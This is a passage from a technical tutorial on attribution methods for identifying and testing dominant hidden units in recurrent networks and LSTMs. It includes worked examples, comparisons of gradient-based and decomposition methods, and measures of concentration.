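# Dominant hidden units in recurrent networks: finding them by attribution and interpreting them

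## Recurrent networks, hidden units and attribution

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a character of text, a frame of sound or a sensor reading. After each element, it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries to the next step. Each number is a hidden unit, which some authors call a "cell" or "neuron". Small research models have a handful of hidden units, and recurrent language models have hundreds or thousands. One or two units account for most of a prediction in some networks, while in others similar information is spread across the whole hidden state, so an analyst has to find out which case applies.

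*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) shows why the hidden state matters with a small example, a network that predicts the next letter of "hello". The network must predict "l" after the first "l" and "o" after the second. The input is the same both times, so the different predictions can only come from the hidden state.

### The simple recurrent update

In the simplest version, the new state depends on the old state and the current input:

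$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, a vector of $n$ hidden units, and $x_t$ is the input at that step, a vector of $m$ numbers. The matrix $W$ ($n \times n$) holds the weights from the old state to the new one, $V$ ($n \times m$) holds the weights from the input, and $b$ is a vector of $n$ constants called biases. Tanh maps each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. The state usually starts at zero. Training sets $W$, $V$ and $b$, and the network then uses the same values at every step.

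The network produces its answer with a readout, $y = U h_T$, where $T$ is the last step and $U$ has one row of weights for each possible answer. The entries of $y$ are scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A classifier applies the readout and softmax once, at the end of the sequence, while a language model applies them at every step. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so we can ask how much of it came from any one unit.

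A network small enough to run by hand comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026. It has two hidden units, takes in two numbers one after the other, and must say which position holds the smaller. In place of tanh it uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and it has no biases. ARC set the weights by hand:

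$$V=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the network receives 3 and then 1, its state after the first input is (3, 0), because ReLU sets the second unit's −3 to 0. At the next step, the old state contributes (−3, 3) and the new input contributes (1, −1). These sum to (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The readout gives scores of −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. If it receives 1 and then 3, the final state is (2, 0) and the scores are 2 and −2.

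### The LSTM and its gates

The simple update has a well-known weakness. The matrix $W$ remixes the entire state at every step, so information from early inputs tends to wash out, and during training the correcting signal has to travel back through the same repeated multiplications, where it tends to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from the 1990s and adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which changes mostly by addition:

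$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + V_g x_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content that can be added to the cell state at step $t$. Each of the four has its own weights $W$ and $V$ and biases $b$. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept (despite the name, a value of 1 keeps everything). The input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden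 state.

The earliest LSTMs had no forget gate and so could not reset a cell, according to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*. Their reference version also has "peephole" connections from the cell state to the gates, which many implementations leave out. They compared it with eight variants, each differing in one respect, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the tanh in the last line were its most important parts. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a later and simpler design, drops the separate cell state and uses a gate to blend the old hidden state with a candidate.

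An LSTM unit thus has two values at each step, one in the cell state $c_t$ and one in the hidden state $h_t$. When its output gate is nearly closed, a unit can hold a large value in $c_t$ while its value in $h_t$ is close to zero, so a plot of $h_t$ alone can miss what the unit is storing.

### Attribution, baseline and ablation

An attribution divides one number that the network computes, the target score, among the inputs or the hidden units. For a choice between two answers, the target score is usually the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In the two-unit network above, with final activations $a$ and $b$, the target score for the input (3, 1) is $2b - 2a = 4$.

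A unit's contribution is measured relative to a reference point called the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image as the baseline for vision networks and an all-zero word vector for text. Its method satisfies completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) distinguishes a feature's influence relative to a baseline from the effect of an infinitesimal change in the feature, which is what a gradient measures. The first unit of the small network has a gradient of −2 but an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing relative to a baseline of zero, even though the score is sensitive to it.

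The choice of baseline can determine the whole attribution, so two correct calculations for the same network and input can give different results. With a baseline of zero for both units, the first unit contributes 0 and the second contributes 4, so the second appears to account for the whole score. With a baseline of (1, 1), the average of the two final states worked out earlier, the first unit is one below its baseline and the second is one above. Each then contributes 2, and the score splits evenly.

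Ablation intervenes on the network instead of dividing its score among units. The analyst replaces a unit's activation with a fixed or unrelated value, runs the rest of the computation, and checks what the network loses. Zeroing the second unit just before the readout lowers the target score from 4 to 0, a tie, but this only repeats the readout's arithmetic. Ablation at an earlier step is more informative. If the analyst zeroes the first unit right after the input 3, the state becomes (0, 0), the second input changes it to (1, 0), and the network gives the wrong answer, even though that unit's contribution at the end was exactly zero. Even in a network with ten weights, a unit's share of the final sum can differ from its role in producing that sum.

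A dominant unit is a hidden unit that contributes far more to a prediction than the others, according to a stated measure such as its share of the target score. There is no standard threshold for how much more it must contribute.

### Why one unit might carry a variable, and why it might not

The LSTM update gives a decent reason to expect such units. For a single unit $j$, the cell update reads

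$$c_{t,j} = f_{t,j}\, c_{t-1,j} + i_{t,j}\, g_{t,j}$$

and no other unit's cell value appears in it. If the forget gate of unit $j$ stays near 1 and its input gate near 0, the value stays put for as long as that lasts, whatever the other units do. The gates do depend on the whole previous hidden state, so other units can affect when unit $j$ takes in something new. But the storage itself runs coordinate by coordinate, and keeping one variable in one unit is an easy solution for training to find. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) has about as clean a case as one could ask for. The task was to recognise strings that interleave six independent sequences of brackets, which takes six counters, and in an LSTM with eight hidden units, six of the units behaved like separate counters.

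One argument against expecting each variable to have its own unit is that the readout and the gates take weighted sums of the hidden state. A weighted sum can pick up information along any direction, such as the difference between two units or a faint pattern over three hundred. In a recurrent network with no tanh or gates, one could rotate the hidden state and adjust the matrices to get the same outputs, so individual units would mean nothing. Tanh and the gates rule out arbitrary rotations, but they do not force each variable into its own unit. Ordinary training does not either, because it penalises only wrong scores, regardless of how the network stores information.

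Larger networks give evidence for both arguments. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) distinguish local, sparse and distributed codes by the fraction of active units that carry the information. In one network, they found grammatical number both in two individual units and, over short distances, in the pattern of the rest. ARC found a mixture in a network with 16 hidden units and 432 weights, whose task is to locate the second-largest of ten numbers. One unit holds approximately the largest input before the latest one, or zero if all those earlier inputs are negative. Four more have similarly compact descriptions. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, and ARC does not claim to understand the network as a whole.

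### The first pictures of single units

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) did much to draw interest to individual units of trained LSTMs with *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained character-level language models on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million), then coloured the text by the activation of one cell at a time. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it acted as a counter of line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code was indented further. Karpathy and colleagues also recorded how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, as expected of units that hold a value for a long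 time.

These were selected examples. In the blog post of the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable function and described the hidden state as largely distributed. The evidence was also correlational, because Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the quotation cell to test whether the network then failed to close its quotations. They did show that the LSTM beat a model limited to the previous 20 characters on closing braces and line breaks. Some part of the network was therefore tracking these things, but the comparison does not show which part.

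Visual tools followed, including *LSTMVis* (2016), which was tested on an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four deep, using an LSTM with two layers of 300 units each. Selecting a stretch at the fourth level brought up several units that were active over it, so even a variable as simple as nesting depth was represented in more than one unit of that network.

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents RNNVis, a tool that describes hidden units by the words that change their values most. For each word, it measures how much each unit changes when the network reads the word, and averages this over every occurrence in a body of text. The average is the unit's expected response to the word, and the words with the largest responses, positive or negative, serve as the unit's description. In an LSTM, the tool measures the change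 in the cell state. Units 48 and 123 of one language model both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs. In a GRU that classified restaurant reviews, the strongly negative words "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display. Ming and colleagues traced this to training data with three positive reviews for every negative one, and after they rebalanced the data, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

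Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changed nearly every unit, and they called the information "highly distributed". This is fair evidence against each word having its own unit, but weaker evidence against dominant units, because a unit that changes a little at every word can still be the only one that matters for a particular prediction. An average response also covers only one step. For a unit that counts line length, it would pick out the line break but not show the counting between breaks. By 2017, Radford and colleagues had also reported a single unit that tracked the sentiment of a text, which is a much stronger claim about one unit than a list of words can support.

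### Two meanings of "memorisation"

The literature uses *memorisation* in two senses. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (Madsen, 2019) uses it to mean holding information over many time steps until it becomes relevant. Karpathy uses it to mean storing the training data when he writes that recurrent networks memorise sequences very well without always generalising in the right way. From here on, *memorisation* means only getting a training example right by storing that example instead of a rule that covers it. Keeping information about an earlier input until it becomes relevant is called *retention*.

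Madsen doubts that visualizing single cells reveals much about retention in general, since what a cell shows depends entirely on the feature it happens to capture. He instead used the size of the gradient to measure how strongly each earlier character affected the network's current prediction of a word. His GRU and LSTM had almost the same overall accuracy (52.0% and 51.4%), but the GRU made better use of distant context. In one example, when the LSTM had only the first letter of "schools", its prediction was sensitive to words from almost the entire sentence but was still far off, which shows that retention does not guarantee a correct prediction.

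Retention also doesn't establish whether a network has learned a rule. The quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. They hypothesise that the cell formed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones, in which case it would be retaining information to apply a rule. But a unit could retain information for just as long if it held a marker that identifies one particular training sequence and retrieves its stored answer. The two units could look the same on a plot of activation against time.

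## Scoring each hidden unit's share of a prediction

A plot of a unit's activation shows when the unit is active, but not how much the prediction depends on it. The size of the activation is also a poor guide, because in a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it doubles the activation without changing any output. ARC rescaled its trained two-unit network in this way until the input weights were exactly +1 and −1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between activations in an image classifier and the drop in the score when the corresponding part of the network was removed.

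A useful score therefore has to combine a unit's activation with its effect on the output. Several formulas do this, but the analyst first has to choose what to explain, at which step, against which baseline and for which examples. Any of these choices can change which unit scores highest.

### Choices before the calculation

The first step is to choose which output score to explain. A probability is a poor choice when the network is confident. If the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by 4, the right answer's probability is 0.982, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the score difference is only about 0.018. A gradient method would then make nearly every unit look unimportant. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) avoids this by explaining the scores that go into the softmax.

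A single raw score has a different problem. A unit that adds 5 to the score of every answer leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet it appears to contribute 5 to the right answer. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the unit's average contribution over all the answers, which removes the shared part. With two answers, subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right one's also removes it. With many answers, the result depends on which wrong answer is subtracted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares "are" with "is" after a plural subject, which isolates grammatical number. Comparing "are" with "table" would also include whatever makes a verb likely at that point. To explain an error, the natural target is the score of the network's actual answer minus the score of the right one.

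The target can be changed to suit the question. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) mostly explains the highest score for each image, but its code also offers the entropy of the output as a target, which measures the network's uncertainty. A positive contribution then means that the unit made the network less certain.

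Next comes the time step, since a unit has a different activation at each one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) splits a network at a hidden layer and writes it as $F(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the hidden layer and $G$ computes the output from it. In a simple recurrent network, the split falls after some step $t$, and the second half also takes in the remaining inputs:

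$$S = G_t(h_t,\, x_{t+1},\dots,x_T)$$

Here $S$ is the target score. At the last step, no inputs remain, so the hidden units account for all of $S$. At an earlier step, the later inputs account for some of it, so the units' contributions alone will not add up to $S$. In an LSTM, the cell state $c_t$ also carries information forward, so each unit has two contributions at every step before the last.

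Scores at the last step show which units hold the result when the network produces its output, while scores at an earlier step show which units hold information that the network uses later. An analyst should not add scores from different steps, because the same information can be in the state at several steps and would be counted each time.

With a baseline of zero, a unit's score includes everything it contributes, even a part that never varies. A unit that stays at 0.9 for every input, with a readout weight of 5, adds 4.5 to every prediction relative to zero. It can look dominant without helping the network tell inputs apart. Relative to its average activation, it contributes nothing. If the baseline is the unit's activation on a matched input, the score counts only the difference between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues pair "The parents" with "The parent", so a unit with the same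 activation for both gets a score of zero. For the many tasks that have no such pairs, they use a baseline of zero.

The analyst can also set the baseline at the input and let the network compute the hidden values from it. An all-zero input does not usually produce an all-zero hidden state, because the biases still act at every step. "A baseline of zero" can therefore mean either a zero input or a zero hidden state, and the two can give different scores.

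Scores for one example explain only one prediction, so a claim about the network needs scores from a set of examples. Averaging the signed scores finds units that consistently support the target, while averaging their absolute values finds units that matter in either direction. A unit that contributes +4 to half of the predictions and −4 to the other half has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 4. The full table of units by examples is also worth keeping, as Melander and colleagues do for 50,000 images, because an average can hide two groups of examples with different dominant units.

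### The exact split of a linear readout

At the last step, the target score is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so each unit's contribution is simply its own term in the sum:

$$S=\sum_j u_j\,h_{T,j},\qquad a_j = u_j\,(h_{T,j}-h'_j)$$

The weight $u_j$ is unit $j$'s readout weight to the right answer minus its readout weight to the wrong answer, $h'_j$ is the unit's baseline value, and $a_j$ is its contribution. The contributions add up exactly to the score minus the baseline score. This method takes very little computation and involves no approximation, so it is the sensible place to start.

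The split is exact only if the readout is linear. If the network normalises the hidden state first, or passes it through another layer, the terms no longer add up to the output and the analyst needs one of the methods below. The split also gives a score of zero to a unit that was essential earlier but has returned to zero by the final step, as happened in the two-unit network.

### Activation times gradient

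For any earlier step, the quickest method multiplies a unit's distance from its baseline by the gradient of the score:

$$a_j=(h_{t,j}-h'_j)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_{t,j}}$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all units at all steps. The formula assumes that the score would keep changing at the same rate all the way back to the baseline. This is true of a linear function, so the method matches the exact split in that case.

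Activation times gradient fails when a function has levelled off. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. For an input of 1, the gradient is zero, so the hidden unit gets a score of zero even though the whole output came through it. In an LSTM, the tanh between the cell state and the hidden state has the same effect. Suppose a unit has a cell value of 5, a fully open output gate and a readout weight of 1. Relative to an empty cell, it adds tanh(5), almost exactly 1, to the prediction's score. But the gradient of tanh at 5 is about 0.00018, so activation times gradient gives the cell only 0.0009. A unit that counts would therefore rank near the bottom once its count is high.

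The error can also go the other way. Suppose that a unit feeds into a ReLU that subtracts 1 from its input before removing negative values. If the unit's activation is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the unit's score is 1.1, eleven times what it adds. (Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same point with an input just below the threshold, but the gradient there is zero, so their example only works just above it.)

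Products cause a third problem. If the score is $pq$, the gradient is $q$ with respect to $p$ and $p$ with respect to $q$. Multiplying each factor by its gradient therefore credits both with the full $pq$, and the total is twice the score. Arora and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs in the gated layers of transformers once the remaining nonlinearity is held constant, and they correct it with a "half rule" that halves the gradient at each product. An LSTM multiplies gates by values at every step, so the method can count contributions twice there too, although the total is not exactly doubled because of the sigmoids.

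### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients deal with levelling off by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the actual value. Applied to a hidden state, the formula is

$$a_j=(h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. All hidden units move together along a straight line, and any later inputs stay fixed. For the cell value of 5, the average gradient between 0 and 5 is about 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 recovers the correct contribution of 1.

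Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the input instead. The input goes in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, the hidden units take whatever values the network computes along the way, and the formula adds up each unit's small effects. Their original version sums over every input separately:

$$a_j=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

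They found this awkward to compute and tested only 100 images as a result. Shrikumar and colleagues then noticed that the sum over inputs is just the chain rule for how fast the hidden unit changes along the route. That leaves

$$a_j=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{k}\big(h_j^{(k)}-h_j^{(k-1)}\big)$$

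In practice, the analyst runs the network on $n$ inputs spaced evenly along the line. At each input, the analyst multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous input. At the last step of a recurrent network, these products, summed over all inputs and units, should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. If they do not, $n$ is too small.

A small made-up example shows how much the variants can differ. Two hidden units have activations $p=x$ and $q=x^2$, and the score is $pq$. As the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so do both activations and the score.

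| Method | Unit p | Unit q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, moving one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, moving both units together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average gradient along the input line, times total change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Conductance gives $q$ more credit because $q$ changes mostly late, when $p$ is already large and each change in $q$ has more effect. Moving both units in a straight line ignores this timing. Both totals are correct, but they measure different things. Conductance uses only hidden states that the network produces for some input, whereas a straight line between two hidden states can pass through combinations that no input would produce. But the inputs conductance uses can be unnatural too, since an input halfway between a word's vector and a zero vector is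 hardly natural.

Several recent transformer studies use the shortcut in the fourth row, calling it "IG-inputs". Arora and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation if the unit changes at a steady rate. They call conductance "arguably the most principled" of these methods, but note that recent benchmarks omit it.

The experimental case for conductance is weaker than the mathematical one. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an image network one at a time (a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places). The resulting drop in the score correlated 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They attribute the second figure partly to the test, since removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient. Conductance did better in another test, in which they used each method to choose a few filters and trained a new classifier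 on those alone. With five filters, accuracy over four sets of labels was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%.

Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between conductance and activation times gradient on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of units furthest from their baseline and compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for activation times gradient. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with reference values and needs no integration, had an error of 145.7 and took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that saturation could make activation times gradient less accurate on other networks, and recurrent networks with tanh and sigmoid gates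 can saturate in many places.

### Following each step through the gates

Gradient methods treat a recurrent network like any other function. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, use the recurrent update itself. Their method, REAT, starts from an update of the form

$$h_t = k_t\odot h_{t-1}+n_t$$

where $k_t$ is the fraction of each unit's old value that the network keeps and $n_t$ is the new content from step $t$. Applying this repeatedly splits the final score by step and by unit:

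$$a_{t,j}=u_j\,\big(h_{t,j}-k_{t,j}\,h_{t-1,j}\big)\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}k_{s,j}$$

The bracket holds what unit $j$ took in at step $t$, and the product is the fraction of it that remains at the final step. Du and colleagues wanted scores for words, so they sum over the units at each step. Summing over the steps for each unit instead recovers the exact split of the readout across units. For studying a dominant unit, the table of unsummed terms is the useful part, because it shows when the unit took in what it holds at the end.

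Suppose a unit's value is 0.8 after the first word. At the second word, the network keeps half of this value and adds 0.1, giving 0.5. A naive method that scores each word by the change in the unit gives 0.8 to the first word and −0.3 to the second. REAT gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The naive method scores the second word negatively, even though it added 0.1, only because the network also discarded half of the first word's contribution at that step.

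In a GRU, $k_t$ is the update gate and the formula holds exactly. In an LSTM, only the cell state has an update of this form, so Du and colleagues approximate the hidden state with $k_t=f_t\odot o_t/o_{t-1}$, which ignores the tanh. The approximation breaks down for large cell values. Take a cell at 5 with the output gate fully open and a readout weight of 1. At the next word, the forget gate halves the cell to 2.5 and the input gate stays shut. The hidden value barely moves, from 1.00 to 0.99, but the formula carries over only 0.50 and gives the remaining 0.49 to a word that added nothing. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the cell state, which needs no approximation:

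$$c_{T,j}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} i_{t,j}\,g_{t,j}\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_{s,j}$$

If the state starts at zero, the intermediate terms cancel and REAT's total is correct for any values of $k_t$, so a correct total is no evidence that REAT has divided the score properly. The total is the same whether every $k_t$ is 1, which gives the naive method, or 0, which assigns the whole score to the last word.

Even the exact GRU version can't fully separate the effects of different words, because the gates and the new content at each step depend on the previous hidden state. If "not" changes how the network processes "dislike", that change counts towards the score for "dislike". Du and colleagues offer phrase scores to capture such combinations, but each phrase score equals the sum of its word scores. Tracing how one unit acts through another requires a separate technique, influence paths.

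Du and colleagues tested REAT on sentiment classifiers with 150 hidden units, trained on film and Yelp reviews. They also tested it on bidirectional GRUs, which read the text in both directions. The main test used 142 film reviews consisting of two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They did not delete single words, because removing even an irrelevant word can lower the probability if it breaks the grammar.

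| Average fall in probability | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Input times gradient | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Naive change in the state | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |

REAT came first on all three networks, but on the GRU, where its formula is exact, it beat input times gradient by only 0.01. With 142 texts and no error bars, that margin means little. REAT's lead over the naive method is larger on every network, which is fair evidence that accounting for forgetting helps.

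The second test checked whether positive adjectives got higher scores than negative ones in texts that contained both. REAT was right in 84% to 93% of cases and had the best or joint best result in five of six comparisons. The test measures agreement with human readers, but a network can use words in ways that no reader would. One of the LSTMs rated "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT traced this to "terribly". Replacing the word with "extremely" turned the prediction positive, which confirms the diagnosis. All of these tests concern scores for words, so they don't show how well the unit-level terms predict the effect of removing a unit.

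### How the variants compare on transformers

The most recent comparisons concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer processes text with attention, which moves information between positions, and feed-forward blocks, whose individual activations are called "neurons". It has no recurrent hidden state. The same formulas apply to both architectures, but the rankings found in transformers may not hold for recurrent networks.

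Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using 300 pairs of sentences to compute the scores and 40 others to test them. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, replaced the activations of the rest with their averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. Their preferred method, RelP, is a corrected form of activation times gradient. It treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of the activation function as constants, and applies the half rule to products. About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. RelP also beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten.

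They also ran a public benchmark whose components are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The average error for Llama was 0.08 both for RelP and for plain activation times gradient with a matched baseline. Averaging the gradient along the input line gave 0.10, integrating over the activations gave 0.16, and a random ranking gave 0.74. Extra integration steps did not help on average, so a method that fixes the failures of a simple gradient in a toy case won't necessarily be more accurate in a large network.

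*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) compared these formulas with direct interventions and with a method that learns the scores by training. In each training step, the method draws a random number $k$ and mostly keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components at their actual values. It blends the others towards their values for a contrasting input, then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The learned method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the runner-up scored 1.95. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned ones mainly on feed-forward blocks and only a little on attention heads. Rankings from direct interventions were close to the learned ones. On a measure that rewards finding a very small sufficient set of components, integrated gradients came close to the standard version of the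 learned method and sometimes beat it.

The same work discusses a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a local change. Integrated gradients have both properties. Learned scores avoid the problem, but they give only a ranking by importance, so an analyst cannot use them to work out what share of a score belongs to one unit.

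For recurrent networks, the most useful result is probably that learned scores closely match the results of direct interventions. Intervening on every component requires one run of the network per component, which takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. An LSTM with 300 hidden units needs only 300 runs for a given step, so there is little reason to rely on gradients alone.

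### Measuring dominance

Once every unit has a contribution $a_j$, two numbers summarise how concentrated the contributions are. The first is the top unit's share of the total absolute contribution, and the second is the effective number of units:

$$\text{top share}=\frac{\max_j|a_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j|a_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

For contributions of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the top share is 6/10, or 0.6, and the effective number is 100/40, or 2.5. The effective number is 1 if one unit contributes everything and $n$ if $n$ units contribute equally. Melander and colleagues use a related measure, the Hoyer index, which rescales the square root of $n_{\text{eff}}$ so that 0 means equal contributions and 1 means a single contributor. The five contributions above have an index of 0.53.

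Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative contributions can cancel. If three units contribute 10, −9.5 and 1, the score is 1.5. The top unit's contribution is nearly seven times the score, but its share of the absolute total is only 0.49. Calling it dominant would ignore the second unit, which is almost as strong in the opposite direction.

Many tiny contributions can have the opposite effect and hide a dominant unit. If one unit contributes 10 and a thousand others contribute 0.02 each, the top share is only a third and the effective number is 9, although the top unit's contribution is 500 times larger than any other. The ratio of the largest contribution to the second largest reveals this dominance, so it is worth reporting alongside the other two numbers.

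A network with no dominant units provides a baseline for comparison. If the contributions of 300 units followed a normal distribution around zero, the effective number would be about 190 and the top share a little over 1%. A top share of 10% would be remarkable in that network but impossible in a network of eight units, where the largest share is at least 12.5%.

The number of hidden units that contribute substantially to a prediction varies widely between networks. In the image classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, between five and ten of 5,484 filters accounted for a typical prediction. In their text classifier, a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction. Melander and colleagues found that contributions were more concentrated than activations at every layer of an image network, so counting active units will tend to overstate how many matter.

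### A two-unit network worked by hand

ARC built a network by hand to find the smaller of two numbers, and it is small enough to check all of this exactly. ARC published the network's weights but no attributions, so the figures below are calculated from those weights. Each baseline is zero, and the target is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score.

For the inputs 3 and then 1, attribution at the final readout assigns the whole target score of 4 to the second unit, as worked out earlier. One step before, the state is (3, 0), and the gradients of the target with respect to the two units are 2 and −2. Activation times gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first unit and 0 for the second, while the last input contributes −2. The total is again 4, but the first unit now accounts for all of the hidden state's share.

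Silencing the first unit throughout leaves the state at (0, 0) after both inputs, so the two answers tie.

| Inputs | State after step 1 | Final state | Step 1: unit 1, unit 2, last input | Final step: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 6, 0, −2 | 0, 4 |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −2, 0, 6 | 4, 0 |
| −1, −3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0, −2, 6 | 0, 4 |
| −3, −1 | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 0, 6, −2 | 4, 0 |

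Reversing the inputs to 1 and then 3 reverses the units' final roles, so the first unit contributes all 4. A negative first number also changes the roles at step one, because the first unit stores the first number if it is positive, while the second unit stores its size if it is negative. At the final step, the first unit holds the difference between the two numbers if the first is smaller, and the second unit holds it if the second is smaller.

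The second answer's score minus the first's is always $2(x_1-x_2)$ and depends linearly on the state after step one. Integrated gradients and conductance therefore give the same figures here as activation times gradient.

Averaging contributions over examples can hide the dominance of one unit in each example. In each row, one unit has a top share of 1 at the final step and the effective number of units is 1. Averaged over the four rows, the absolute contributions are 2 and 2, which gives a top share of 0.5 and an effective number of 2. An analyst who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the two units contribute equally in each row.

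A matched baseline changes the units' contributions again, even for a single example. If the baseline for 3 and 1 is the final state for 1 and 3, each unit contributes 4. The total is 8 because the score difference between the second answer and the first rises from −4 to 4. So a claim that the second unit dominates this network is incomplete without a time step, a baseline and a set of examples. With a baseline of zero, the second unit dominates at the final step when the second number is smaller, and at step one when the first number is negative.

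## Testing whether a high-scoring unit matters

A high attribution score is a reason to suspect that a unit matters, but checking this requires changing the unit and running the network again. If the network does much worse with the unit silenced, the unit is necessary. An analyst can also test whether the unit is sufficient by silencing all the others and seeing whether the network still does well. Both tests need a comparison with other units, since damage almost anywhere in a network does some harm.

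The tests also need examples that weren't used to rank the units. The top scorer among 300 units usually ranks first partly by chance, and testing it on the same examples would let that chance inflate the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used 1,000 examples per task to select important parts of transformers and 200 others to measure the effect of removing them.

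### What to put in the unit's place

When an analyst silences a unit, the replacement value can determine the result. The common choices are zero, the unit's mean over many examples, and its value on another example drawn at random.

Zeroing a unit can change the score even when the unit carries no information about the input. Suppose a unit equals 5 on every input and has a readout weight of 1. Zeroing it lowers the score by 5, but replacing it with its mean, or with its value on another example, leaves the score unchanged.

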